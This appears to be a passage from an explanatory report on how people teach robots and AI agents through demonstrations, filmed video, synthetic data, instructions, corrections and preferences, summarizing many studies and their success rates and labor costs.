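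### Filming people instead of steering robots

People are faster with their own hands than with a robot's. Fan and colleagues' operators were 2.6 to 5.3 times faster, and Zhao and colleagues measured an average speedup of 5.4 across four two-person tasks. Lee and colleagues collected 214 demonstrations per person-hour by filming and 38 by teleoperation. Filming took one person instead of two, needed only a fixed camera, and required no training. At that rate, the household's 1,000 demonstrations would take less than five hours.

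The video then needs converting because it shows a human hand and contains no robot actions. Lee and colleagues' program, RoboTryOn, removes the person's arm from selected frames and paints in the robot's. A second model generates the frames in between, following the movement of the person's hand, and a third estimates the joint movements that would produce the resulting video. The table shows how policies trained on different mixtures of data performed on four pick-and-place tasks.

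| Demonstrations per task | Person-hours for all four tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 teleoperated | 1.05 | 18.8 |
| 50 teleoperated | 5.26 | 47.3 |
| 50 filmed | 0.93 | 35.7 |
| 100 filmed | 1.87 | 51.8 |
| 50 teleoperated and 50 filmed | 6.20 | 71.4 |

Training on 100 filmed demonstrations gave about the same result as training on 50 teleoperated ones, with roughly a third of the labor. Adding filmed demonstrations to the teleoperated ones worked best and took less than one extra hour.

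The saving was larger on seven new tasks, such as pouring from a bottle and brushing a marked area, for which nobody teleoperated the robot. A policy trained only on the teleoperated pick-and-place tasks succeeded at these 3 percent of the time on one robot and 1 percent on another. Adding 50 videos of every task to its training raised those rates to 73 and 47 percent. Fifty videos take about 14 minutes to record. The scoring was fairly lenient, though. Pouring counted as a success once the robot tilted the bottle over the cup, and a robot that did only one hand's part of a two-handed task got half credit.

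In return, this approach requires computing time, plus a few hours of teleoperation for each new type of robot. Converting a 15-second film takes nearly 12 minutes on one data-center processor, so 100 films take about 19 hours. The camera has to stay where the robot's head camera would be. The film also doesn't show how hard the person is gripping, which matters for tasks like pushing a plug into a tight socket. No version of the policy enabled the second robot to load an air fryer, partly because the estimated finger movements weren't precise enough.

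Sensor gloves can record the grip, but they bring back some of the equipment costs. Fan and colleagues' recording rooms have 14 cameras each, and someone has to scan every object in 3D beforehand. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DexViTac*, built a portable alternative with motion-tracking gloves, pressure sensors on the fingertips, a wide-angle camera, and a small computer in a backpack. They report collecting more than 248 demonstrations per hour with it.

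Converted demonstrations can also train weaker policies than teleoperated ones do. Trained on equal numbers of demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in every trial of Fan and colleagues' three test tasks with teleoperated data and in 80 percent of trials with converted data. Without a camera on the robot's wrist, the rates were 83 and 47 percent. This comparison favors teleoperation because the operators could have recorded several times as many demonstrations with gloves in the same time.

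How much labor a household would save depends on how many robot demonstrations it still needs. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on 60 human demonstrations and then on 30 teleoperated robot demonstrations. The policy did better on all four tasks than one trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations, but collecting its data took only 8 to 25 percent less time, because the 30 teleoperated demonstrations accounted for most of the work.

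### One demonstration, thousands of variations

A program can also generate many demonstrations from one. Strong and colleagues start with one video of a person doing the task and a phone scan of the objects. Their program tracks how each object moves, works out how a robot could grasp it, and creates 3D models of similar objects from photographs. It then puts different pairs of objects in new positions, adapts the movement to fit them, and renders the result as a robot demonstration. A person spends about a minute recording the video and scan. The computer takes about 25 minutes to prepare and two hours to generate 2,000 demonstrations.

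On the coffee-machine task, a policy trained on these 2,000 demonstrations succeeded 90 percent of the time, while one trained on 150 teleoperated demonstrations succeeded 62 percent of the time. The variety of objects explains much of the difference, since the generated data covered 16 mugs and 9 machines. When the program varied only the positions of the original mug and machine, success stayed at 36 to 38 percent.

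It took about 1,320 generated demonstrations to match the success rate of the 150 teleoperated ones. At 3.6 seconds each, plus preparation, generating them takes about an hour and three-quarters of computing, compared with two hours of teleoperation. Generating demonstrations therefore saves little time overall, but it takes a minute of a person's work instead of two hours. Both methods also need about half an hour to set up the robot.

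Moving the objects around independently can break accidental links like the one between the cup and the bowl. But the program must first identify what has to stay the same. In Strong and colleagues' system, a vision-language model selects the decisive moment of the video and helps determine which parts of the objects matter, such as the rim of a mug when pouring. If the model gets either wrong, all 2,000 demonstrations could contain the same mistake. The method also works only with rigid objects, so it can't help with folding clothes.

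*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) requires no demonstration. The user films the workspace and types an instruction, such as "put the blue block into the red bowl". A language model translates this into goals for a planning program, which finds suitable movements in a 3D copy of the workspace. The system then varies and renders these movements. The language model can choose only from goals and checks that engineers wrote beforehand, so the system considers a requirement such as keeping a full cup upright only if there is a check for it.

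The computer took 36 minutes to produce the first demonstration of the block task, and 95 minutes for a longer task with two pieces of fruit. Each later demonstration took a few seconds. The system is faster overall than teleoperation only beyond 73 demonstrations of the block task and 168 of the fruit task. The user performs one scan and one calibration and gives one instruction, however many demonstrations the system generates.

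Sato and colleagues compared 1,000 generated demonstrations with 100 teleoperated ones in 15 trials per task. π0.5 performed about equally well with either, succeeding 14 times with generated data and 13 with teleoperated data on the block task, and 13 and 12 times on the fruit task. SmolVLA, the smaller model, succeeded on the fruit task only once with generated data and four times with teleoperated data, and more generated demonstrations didn't help.

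### Robots that practice under supervision

Zheng and colleagues trained a policy on 300 human demonstrations, then let an AI agent watch it work and step in when it failed, for example by repositioning the gripper after it missed a pen. One person supervised four robots for about six hours while the robots recorded 600 successful runs, and a simulator produced 600 more. The team then trained the policy on all 1,500 recordings.

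Including the 32 hours for the original demonstrations, this took about 38 person-hours, compared with 64 for collecting 600 demonstrations by hand. Policies trained on 600 human demonstrations succeeded 68 percent of the time, while a policy that had learned from the agent's corrections succeeded 79 percent of the time without the agent's help in detecting and repairing mistakes. But the 38 hours exclude preparing and debugging the simulation, and nobody recorded how long that took. For a single household, it could easily take longer than the 26 hours saved.

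### How many examples does a pretrained model need?

Large models already have some skill from earlier training, which should reduce the number of demonstrations they need for each new task. The table shows how often such models succeeded after further training on teleoperated or other human demonstrations. Rows from different studies aren't directly comparable because the robots and tests differ. GR00T is a robot model from Nvidia.

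| Study | Model | Task | Demonstrations per task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | π0.5 | Put objects in a container | 10 | 18.8 |
| | | | 50 | 47.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | π0.5 | Five everyday tasks | 60 | 32.8 |
| | | | 120 | 68.4 |
| | GR00T | The same five tasks | 60 | 9.2 |
| | | | 120 | 24.4 |
| Sato and colleagues | π0.5 | Put a block in a bowl | 100 | 86.7 |
| | | Put two fruits on a plate | 100 | 80.0 |
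| Strong and colleagues | π0.5 | Put various mugs on coffee machines | 150 | 62 |

So it is reasonable to assume that the household would need to give 100 demonstrations per task, though the true number may be higher. Even then, the robot would fail at a simple task about once in every five to eight attempts.

Pretraining helps. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the broadly pretrained model π0.5 succeeded in 100 percent of trials with a wrist camera and 83 percent without one, while Diffusion Policy, a smaller model without such broad pretraining, averaged 77 percent on the same teleoperated data. The difference was largest for pouring, where Diffusion Policy succeeded in only 4 of 10 trials.

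π0.5 dates from 2025, and a newer model might need fewer examples. Lee and colleagues also tested RLDX-1, released in 2026. With 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.3 percent for π0.5. Without demonstrations of the seven new tasks, it never succeeded at any of them. Two models are a small sample, but neither could extend what it had learned about picking up objects to pouring or brushing.

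A policy can learn more from the same number of robot demonstrations if it is first trained on data for the same tasks that is easier to collect. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, trained a policy on 80 robot demonstrations of each of four tasks. In unfamiliar scenes, it succeeded 8.8 percent of the time. When they first trained it on 500 simulated and 500 human demonstrations per task, the rate rose to 62.5 percent. The additional data also took work to collect. People could record human demonstrations five times as fast as robot ones, so the 500 human demonstrations for each task took about as long as another 100 on the robot.

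### Who does the work, and who pays for it?

Trained operators currently do much of this work, recording the same few movements for whole shifts. Paxini, the company behind RoboPaint, has built many recording rooms for this work. Filming lets people who have never steered a robot do it too. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the human demonstrations didn't require an experienced operator, and the people who gave them reset the scene themselves.

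A company can pay for such recordings once and spread the cost over everyone who uses the resulting model. According to Strong and colleagues, developers pretrain vision-language-action models on more than a million robot recordings. At the two rates used in the household estimate, a million demonstrations would take 26,000 to 107,000 person-hours. Divided among 100,000 households, that is 16 minutes to a little over an hour each. If every household demonstrated its own ten tasks instead, each would need 26 to 107 hours, and most would be teaching their robots the same things.

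A shared model can cover what households have in common, such as how to grip a mug, but each household still has to teach its own rules, like the one about the red-handled knife. If ten demonstrations were enough for each of its ten tasks, a household would need about 3 to 11 hours to give them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, π0.5 succeeded only 18.8 percent of the time after ten teleoperated demonstrations per task.

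## Why do untrained users struggle to give useful demonstrations?

A beginner can often get a robot through a task and still produce a recording that teaches it little. In 2010, Cakmak and Thomaz had everyday people teach a robot a concept and compared their teaching with a theoretically optimal strategy. Without instructions, people fell short of that strategy in several ways. They could teach much faster when they used it, but parts of it didn't come naturally. Teaching a movement is harder, because the person also has to perform it, usually through an unfamiliar device.

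### Hands, tongs and joysticks

Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, asked 24 novices to stack foam and Lego blocks in four ways. One was teleoperation, in which participants held a controller and the robot arm copied its movements.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Target area left uncovered (cm²) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
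| Bare hand | 44 | 9.8 | 17 |
| Tongs with sensors | 73 | 13.4 | 24 |
| Kinesthetic teaching | 319 | 30.1 | 48 |
| Teleoperation | 715 | 148 | 64 |

Participants found it physically strenuous to move the robot's arm by hand and mentally demanding to teleoperate it. They were quickest with a bare hand, but a robot can't always repeat what a hand does. To turn a block over, most of them rolled it in their fingers, which isn't realistic for a two-finger gripper. When they used tongs, they twisted their whole arm, as the robot would have to.

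Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared kinesthetic teaching with two alternatives, a joystick and hand gestures that steered the arm from a distance. Eight participants gave 168 demonstrations, and the robot normally replayed each one at least three times. The table shows how often the replays succeeded and how long the demonstrations took.

| Method | Drop a peg in a bowl | Touch a point with a probe | Wrap a cable |
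|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic | 88% (17 s) | 83% (20 s) | 58% (24 s) |
| Joystick | 99% (26 s) | 80% (39 s) | 53% (65 s) |
| Gestures | 93% (38 s) | 72% (42 s) | 49% (75 s) |

In tests by Vanc and colleagues, the joystick worked best for the peg task, which mainly required reaching straight down. It was slow for the other tasks because users had to move and turn the gripper in separate steps. Gesture recordings became messy when users tried to line up the probe. A cloned policy would learn to predict these stops and wobbles too, because its loss treats every recorded action the same. The study tested only replay, so its results don't show how much this would harm a learned policy.

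Most failed replays came from poor handling, such as a slipping grip, rather than from misunderstanding the task. But some participants left out the final step of putting the object down, so a policy that copied their recordings perfectly would still leave the task unfinished.

### Which situations do people choose to show?

In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 24 novices used a joystick to teach a robot arm to draw a path through a maze on a whiteboard. The robot had to reach the goal from anywhere in a marked starting zone, and participants gave as many demonstrations as they thought it needed. Nineteen planned a grid of starting points. Two chose points at random; one gave 18 demonstrations and the other gave 23.

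Participants then had three training rounds with an augmented-reality headset. After each demonstration, the program tested the robot across the whole zone, and the headset showed where the robot's performance was most uncertain. When participants later taught the robot without this help, the median number of demonstrations fell from 6 or 7 to 4. They gave these demonstrations mostly at the corners of the zone, and the robot succeeded from about as many points as before.

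Sakr and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of points covered divided by the number of demonstrations. They report that efficiency rose by 146 percent in one group and 198 percent in another when participants taught a new task. These figures probably overstate the effect of training, because the new task had only 32 test points instead of 56 and the study had no untrained group for comparison. A drop from 6 or 7 demonstrations to 4 with the same coverage would raise efficiency by only 50 to 75 percent.

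The maze also made it unusually easy to plan which situations to demonstrate, because the board had a marked starting zone. In a kitchen, nobody marks out the range of situations to cover, and a person who places the cup at evenly spaced points across the counter may still leave the bowl beside the cup every time.

Some tasks vary in ways that a grid can't cover. A robot that sets the table must handle any number of guests, so it helps to teach it reusable parts of the task, such as placing one fork. Most people don't do this unprompted. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, gave 28 participants three hours of practice with different kinds of task, and showed them an expert's solution after each one. Participants became faster and better at dividing up tasks they hadn't seen before. But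 the researchers scored the divisions with a rubric, so it isn't clear how much better a robot would have performed.

### Recovering from mistakes

A flawless demonstration doesn't show how to recover from a mistake, and users may delete attempts in which they fumbled and recovered. DAgger relies on people to supply the missing corrections, but they often do it badly. When correcting a self-driving car, for example, they may turn the wheel too far or react too late.

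*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) treats these errors as personal habits that a program can learn and correct, whereas the noisily rational model treats them as random slips. In a driving simulator, 76 people watched prerecorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. A planning program had already calculated the right steering angle for every moment. A neural network learned to predict the difference between a person's steering angle and the right one, using the person's steering around that moment and a few numbers that describe their style. For a new user, the program learns only those numbers, using the same drives.

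With 42 new participants, the program made the corrections 37.6 percent more accurate. The car reached its goal 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behavioral cloning. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted later. The method requires practice tasks with known right answers, and it relies on a person's habits carrying over to the real task. It also can't detect when a person had a different goal in mind, though it can correct a late turn toward the goal.

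### The same task in several ways

People often do the same thing differently without noticing. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass a bowl on the left, which we can write as a sideways speed of −1, and half pass it on the right, at +1. A clone trained to minimize the squared error chooses the speed *a* that makes this average as small as possible:

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The minimum is at a = 0, so the robot drives straight into the bowl, although every demonstration avoided it.

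Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tested what happens when new people add to an existing set of demonstrations. They trained a policy on recordings of a skilled operator placing a nut on a peg in simulation. Then they asked 16 people for ten successful demonstrations each, with or without guidance, and retrained the policy with each person's data. In two further tasks, four people gave demonstrations first without guidance and then with it. The table shows the policies' average success rates in percent.

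| Task | Original policy | After unguided demonstrations | After guided demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 13.3 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Hammer in drawer | 24.7 | 20.8 | 31.8 |
| Egg from pan to plate (real robot) | 60.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |

Without guidance, more demonstrations made the policy worse on average. In the egg task, the original operator tipped the pan forward, but an unguided participant tipped it sideways. The retrained policy moved both sideways and forward, and failed.

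Guided participants first watched five examples of the original style. As they worked, a light turned red if, in a familiar situation, they did something the original policy would be unlikely to do. In unfamiliar situations the program accepted any action, because new data is useful there. The gain in the nut task was small compared with the differences between participants, and practice may explain part of the gains in the other two tasks.

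This guidance also assumes that the first demonstrator's way is the right one. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned to pour cereal before milk. A user who prefers to pour the milk first would see a red light for demonstrating what they want.

Some policies can represent several solutions instead of averaging them, but they may need more data to do so. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, trained diffusion policies on sets of 30 simulated demonstrations. Every demonstration succeeded, and the starting positions varied at random. The sets differed only in how consistently the task was performed.

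| Demonstrations | Grasping (% success) | Inserting a peg (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Varied path | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Varied gripper angle | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Varied timing | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The researchers chose 30 as the smallest number that reliably gave good results, so a larger set might have worked despite more variation. The result doesn't contradict the advice to move the bowl or use different mugs, because here the demonstrator responded to similar scenes in different ways for no reason the learner could observe.

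### Can novices recognize and learn good teaching?

A demonstration can complete the task and still be poor training data. Sun and colleagues recruited 20 novices, who moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual gripper at their fingertips. The team replayed all the demonstrations on a robot to confirm that they worked, but policies trained on 30 demonstrations from a single participant succeeded only 14 to 22 percent of the time on average.

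Half of the participants then gave 90 practice demonstrations with three visual cues: a corridor for the path, a marker for the gripper angle and a bar for the speed. The other half practiced just as much without the cues. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without help. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded, in percent.

| Task | Trained with cues: before | After | Practice only: before | After |
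|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism (practiced) | 14 | 75 | 17 | 15 |
| Lift a cube | 22 | 91 | 22 | 25 |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | – | 55 | – | 0 |

Practice alone made almost no difference. In the group that only practiced, the angles at which the gripper closed on the prism differed by about 21 degrees on average both before and after practice. In the trained group, the average difference fell from about 19 degrees before training to 4 degrees after it. Two months later, with no further training, the trained group's policies picked up five kinds of fruit 85 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the other group.

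The 2026 study is the strongest evidence here that novices can learn to teach, because it includes a comparison group and tests the robot's performance. An earlier experiment by the same team, *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), also found that guidance helped novices teach skills they hadn't practiced. But experts set the 2026 study's cues for one robot and one learning method, and teaching a different learner might require different habits.

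None of these studies asked novices to sort good demonstrations from bad ones, but there are signs that they would struggle. In the block-stacking study, participants were about equally confident that the robot could learn from each method, although teleoperation left 15 times as much of the target uncovered as the bare hand did. In the maze study, 8 of the 24 participants thought they had done worse after training, even though efficiency had improved overall. One of them, who had gone from 16 demonstrations to four, doubted that four were enough. People seem to need to see what the robot has learned, which a recording alone doesn't show.

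### Showing what not to do

Demonstrators could also record mistakes on purpose. The method in *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) measures how much time each recording spends in each part of the space of possible states. It adds the measurements from good demonstrations and subtracts those from bad ones. The robot then plans movements that roughly match the resulting distribution of time.

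In a test of the method on recordings of 24 novices trying to balance a pole on a simulated cart, a controller that learned from three successful and three failed attempts kept the pole up longer than one that learned only from successes. This shows that failed attempts can be useful. It doesn't show that novices know which mistakes to demonstrate, because the failures came from an earlier study in which they were trying to succeed.

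In another simulation, a robot arm had to clean a table without touching an object on it. With five good demonstrations, it sometimes hit the object. With only two bad ones, it rarely hit the object but left much of the table uncleaned. With three good and two bad ones, it never hit the object in ten runs and usually cleaned the whole table.

Bad demonstrations could help with constraints that good ones never reveal, such as the rule against carrying coffee over a laptop. The person could move the cup over the laptop once and label the recording as bad. But the label applies to the whole recording, so the method would also penalize the harmless parts of the route, unless good demonstrations passed through them often enough to offset this. The person also still has to think of the rule before they can demonstrate breaking it.

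### Recording a task on a computer

Recording a task on a computer avoids the physical difficulties, since a mouse click is easy to perform and repeat, but the learner still has to work out what the click meant. Suppose someone opens the top email in their inbox, downloads the attached electricity bill, and saves it in a folder called "March". A simple macro repeats these steps in April, so it opens whichever email is now at the top and saves any attachment in the March folder.

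Programming by demonstration (PBD) tries to infer a more general rule, such as "find the newest bill and save it under the current month". The drawback, according to McDaniel, is that machine learning can be "temperamental, unreliable, and, to the untrained user, mysterious". If the program guesses the wrong rule, the user may not find out until it misfiles a bill, and may not know how to correct the rule. McDaniel proposes letting users give hints by pointing out the data that matters. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) also draws a usability lesson from the failure of these systems.

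AI agents have revived the idea. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* announced a feature for recording workflows. The user presses a record button, performs the steps in the browser, and saves the result as a shortcut. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* recommends the feature for repetitive tasks "that follow the same pattern each time".

An agent built on a language model could plausibly do better than a macro, because it can recognize that "March" is a month and find a button that has moved. But it would be relying on what most people would mean, and this user may want all the bills from one winter in the March folder. Success at tasks that follow the same pattern each time wouldn't show that the agent had inferred the right rule from one recording, because those tasks require the least generalization.

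Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* warns that ambiguous terms in typed instructions can make the agent handle the same task differently each time, and suggests adding examples and specific criteria. Users can also make the agent ask before every action. In April, they could then catch the wrong folder before the agent saves the bill, but they would have to supervise a task they had hoped to hand off.

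## Can words, corrections or questions replace some demonstrations?

If a browser agent files the April bill under "March", the user can type "use the current month" instead of recording the task again. A demonstration conveys detail, but an instruction can state a goal or an exception directly. People can also correct a robot while it works, or choose between two behaviors.

| Channel | Conveys well | Main weakness |
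|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Movement and detail | Doesn't show which details matter |
| Instruction | Goals, exceptions and prohibitions | May be vague or ambiguous |
| Correction | What is wrong with the current behavior | The robot has to make the error first |
| Choice between two behaviors | Which trade-off the person prefers | Each answer gives at most one bit of information |

*Show or Tell?* (2020) describes an experiment in which people taught others the values of various objects, either by demonstration or by chat. Chat gave more precise information when it worked, but it relied on teacher and learner seeing the same things. When the researchers removed some of this shared visual information, teachers using chat struggled to describe general rules and instead gave the values of individual objects. Teachers who demonstrated hardly changed their approach, and their learners reliably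 picked up the rough pattern but missed finer differences.

A robot's camera and its user also often see different things, which is a reason for caution about relying on words. But *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found, in simulations with artificial agents, that teaching by language was less affected when the teacher was bad at the task, and that teaching by demonstration failed when data was limited.

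### A sentence in place of a demonstration

Goyal and colleagues built a system for the robot that has learned to go to one side of a table and should now go to the other. It reuses the old demonstration as follows:

1. The program takes the last state of the demonstration as the old goal.
2. A neural network combines this goal with a sentence, such as "Go to the opposite side of the wide table", and predicts the coordinates of the new goal, *g*.
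3. Another network estimates the distance d(s, g) from any state *s* to the new goal. It has learned from other demonstrations that later states are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones.
4. The program rewards each step by how much closer it brings the robot to the goal:

   R(s, s′) = d(s, g) − d(s′, g)

5. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that collects a high total reward.

If the robot starts 10 units from the predicted goal and stops 2 units away, its total reward is 8, whatever route it takes. This reward has the same form as potential shaping, but the potential isn't fixed at zero where the task ends, so the total is higher when the robot stops closer to the predicted goal.

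Goyal and colleagues also adapt the old policy directly. One network predicts the action for the old task, and another uses the sentence to change that action into one for the new task. With sentences written by people, the adapted policy completed only 15 percent of the tasks in one test environment and 4 percent in the other, but it was a much better starting point for reinforcement learning than a random policy.

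In one environment, the robot had to move two pieces of furniture on a 5-by-5 grid. In the other, it had to navigate around an open area with four pieces of furniture. The table shows how many attempts succeeded within a fixed amount of training.

| What the robot learned from | Moving furniture | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 121 | 0.3 |
| Reward based on a person's sentence | 2,996 | 248 |
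| Reward based on a template sentence | 3,828 | 317 |
| Reward based on the true goal | 4,403 | 337 |
| Reward based on a person's sentence, plus the adapted policy | 8,517 | 431 |

The combined method beat even using the true goal because the count includes successes early in training, when the adapted policy had a head start. The count therefore measures how quickly the robot learned, and doesn't show that it ended up better. Most of the gap between using a person's sentence and using the true goal came from predicting the wrong goal, while the estimated distances worked well.

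The rooms were much simpler than a real home. The program received a list of the objects and their exact coordinates, and each environment had only three kinds of change, such as moving closer to an object or going to its opposite side. Training used 15,000 pairs of tasks per environment, with a demonstration of both tasks in each pair. A planning program produced these demonstrations, and the user can skip giving one only because of this training.

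*Zero-shot Task Adaptation using Natural Language* (Goyal, Mooney and Niekum, 2021) describes an earlier version of the system, which needed both a demonstration and a person's sentence. The task was to arrange blocks on three shelves. One variant identified the right arrangement 73 percent of the time when given both, 22 percent with only the demonstration, and 3 percent with only the sentence. Because the researchers wrote most of the sentences so that they didn't specify the task on their own, the 3 percent doesn't mean that instructions are generally useless.

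People also had trouble describing only what had changed. When the researchers showed crowdworkers pictures of both tasks, many described the whole new task. The researchers then hid the pictures and asked the workers to reword template sentences instead. About 15 percent of the sampled rewordings were ambiguous or uninformative. One worker turned "after the second step" into "after the subsequent advance". The best version of the system succeeded 97.8 percent of the time with template sentences and 75.7 percent with the workers' wording.

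### Showing and telling together

A person can also give both a demonstration and an instruction for the same task, so that each clarifies what is ambiguous in the other. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022) gives the example of a robot that sees someone put a cup in a red container at the front left of a table. If the containers later change places, the robot can't tell from the demonstration alone whether the cup belongs in the red container, the front one or the left one. Adding the words "in the red container" removes this ambiguity. If the instruction uses an unfamiliar name for the cup, the demonstration shows which object the name refers to.

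They trained simulated robot policies on 198 tasks of this kind and tested them on 102 others that involved new objects, colors and shapes. For each new task, the policies received one demonstration, one instruction, or both.

| Given for the new task | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 17.1 |
| Demonstration | 20.8 |
| Both | 25.8 |

None of these rates is high. A robot that handled objects perfectly but chose the object and the container at random would succeed 17 percent of the time, and a policy trained directly on the test tasks reached 69 percent. In an easier test with familiar objects, combining the instruction and the demonstration again worked best, and the instruction alone did better than the demonstration alone.

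To estimate how many demonstrations the instruction could replace, Yu and Mooney trained the demonstration-only policy further on demonstrations of the new tasks. It needed about 50 per task to match the policy that had received one demonstration and one instruction. Zheng and colleagues recorded 6.4 minutes of work per demonstration, and at that rate 50 would take more than five hours. The figure of 50 is rough because success rose only from 23.4 percent with 10 extra demonstrations to 26.1 percent with 50, and the results varied by about two to three points. Yu and Mooney also designed the tasks so that a demonstration alone would be ambiguous, so an instruction helped more than it would on many other tasks.

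### Pointing out what matters

The kitchen robot needs a hint that the cup matters and the bowl doesn't, more than it needs a new goal. Dai and colleagues built a system called CIVIL that uses such hints. Before demonstrating, the person sticks small printed markers on the important objects, which takes less than 15 seconds. They can also name objects while demonstrating, for example by saying "pick up the cup".

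An image program finds the marked and named objects in the recordings and blacks out everything else. The robot then learns to predict the person's actions from these masked images, and part of its network also learns to estimate the markers' positions. A second network learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the robot no longer needs markers or spoken hints after training.

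In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right side of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while ordinary cloning and four other methods succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. When the block was on the sides, CIVIL succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and the others more than 50 percent.

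Besides the hints, CIVIL had the advantage of training on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labeled with the block's exact position. Some of these images probably showed the block in the middle of the table, so that position may have been new only to the part of the system that chooses actions. A household could collect such images by moving a marked cup around the counter, which is easier than giving more demonstrations but still takes time.

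Ten people then taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with hints and five without, and they gave on average about 9 demonstrations with hints and 11 without. Dai and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained one policy on seven minutes of data with hints (13 demonstrations) and another on seven minutes without (15 demonstrations). The policy trained with hints succeeded more than 77 percent of the time, and the other about 40 percent.

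In this test, spending some of the time on hints worked better than spending all of it on demonstrations. It is less clear how much of the gain came from inferring the person's intent. The cup always started in the same place, yet the policy without hints failed to pick it up in 48 percent of tests, compared with 15 percent for CIVIL. Clutter may have caused some of the failures without hints, but the markers also gave CIVIL precise positions to learn from, which would have improved its skill. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so beginners might find it harder to choose what to mark.

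### Instructions that structure the policy

People can also explain how to do a task, which goes further than naming the objects. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, use a language model to turn such explanations into a small program. The demonstrations then set the numbers in it. For example, a user might tell a simulated car to keep a steady speed. The program could then be

gas = w × (desired speed − current speed)

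with *w* and the desired speed left for the demonstrations to fill in. If they give a desired speed of 60 and a *w* of 0.01, a car traveling at 40 gets 0.2 on the gas pedal. Nothing outside the formula can affect the pedal, so the policy has far fewer opportunities to rely on an irrelevant cue.

The system also shows the user a plain-English description of the program. Users can test the car, then add or remove instructions and demonstrations until they are satisfied. In a study with 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, half taught a racing car this way and half gave only demonstrations to an ordinary neural network. The researchers tested six hypotheses. The speed differences in the table can be compared with the average speed on the practiced track, which was about 50 in both groups.

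| Hypothesis about teaching with instructions | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| It needs less demonstration data for similar performance | 5,455 compared with 9,699 | Yes |
| The car does better on new tracks | Average speed 8.1 higher | Yes |
| It does better from unusual starting positions | 8.5 higher | Yes |
| It does better when noise disturbs its controls | 11.0 higher | Yes |
| Users rate its performance more highly | Yes for the practiced track, no clear difference for new tracks | Partly |
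| The system is no less usable | Usability score of 27.8 in both groups | Yes |

The figures in the first row presumably count recorded time steps. Zhu and colleagues describe them as numbers of demonstrations, but they are far too large for that. As time steps, they would equal about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving, so teaching with instructions would have saved about three minutes of demonstration. It didn't clearly save time overall, because participants who gave instructions took 36 minutes on average and the others took 28, a difference that could be due to chance.

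The instructions were short, averaging 55 tokens per person, and ranged from "Stay within the grey track" to advice about corners. When the language model designed the program without them, the car did worse in every test. The car also did worse when the instructions only determined which inputs an ordinary network received.

Driving suits this method because most people can explain the basics, and the program received the car's speed and the shape of the road as numbers. A household robot would have to extract such quantities from camera images. People also can't use the instructions to get better driving than they demonstrated. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the program treats that speed as fast.

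### Corrections and choices

A correction starts from what the robot is already doing. Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm onto a path around it. The learner can treat this as a sign that the new path is better than the planned one:

w · Φ(corrected path) ≥ w · Φ(planned path)

Φ lists the feature totals along a path, and *w* holds the weights the learner infers. Like a demonstrated detour, the push sets only a minimum penalty for crossing the laptop. The owner didn't have to think of the rule about the laptop before teaching, because the robot's mistake reminded them of it.

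The learner can still draw the wrong conclusion from the push. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) notes that corrections are hard to interpret when the robot cannot adequately represent what the person cares about. A robot that doesn't track the distance to the laptop might conclude that the owner prefers that side of the counter. People usually correct a robot by pushing it, but *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of changing the scene, so the owner could move the laptop instead of the arm.

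Choosing between behaviors requires no physical skill. The robot shows two, such as a short route over the laptop and a longer one around it, and the person picks one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines demonstrations, corrections and choices in one reward model. Demonstrations provide information about the whole movement, corrections refine parts of it, and choices add the person's judgment of behavior they have watched.

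*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in theory, asking a person to choose between pairs of paths narrows down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that the recorded path is at least as good as others from the same starting point, and a correction compares two paths that share a starting point. A choice can also compare paths with different starting points. But the proof concerns the full set of possible comparisons, which is more than anyone could answer.

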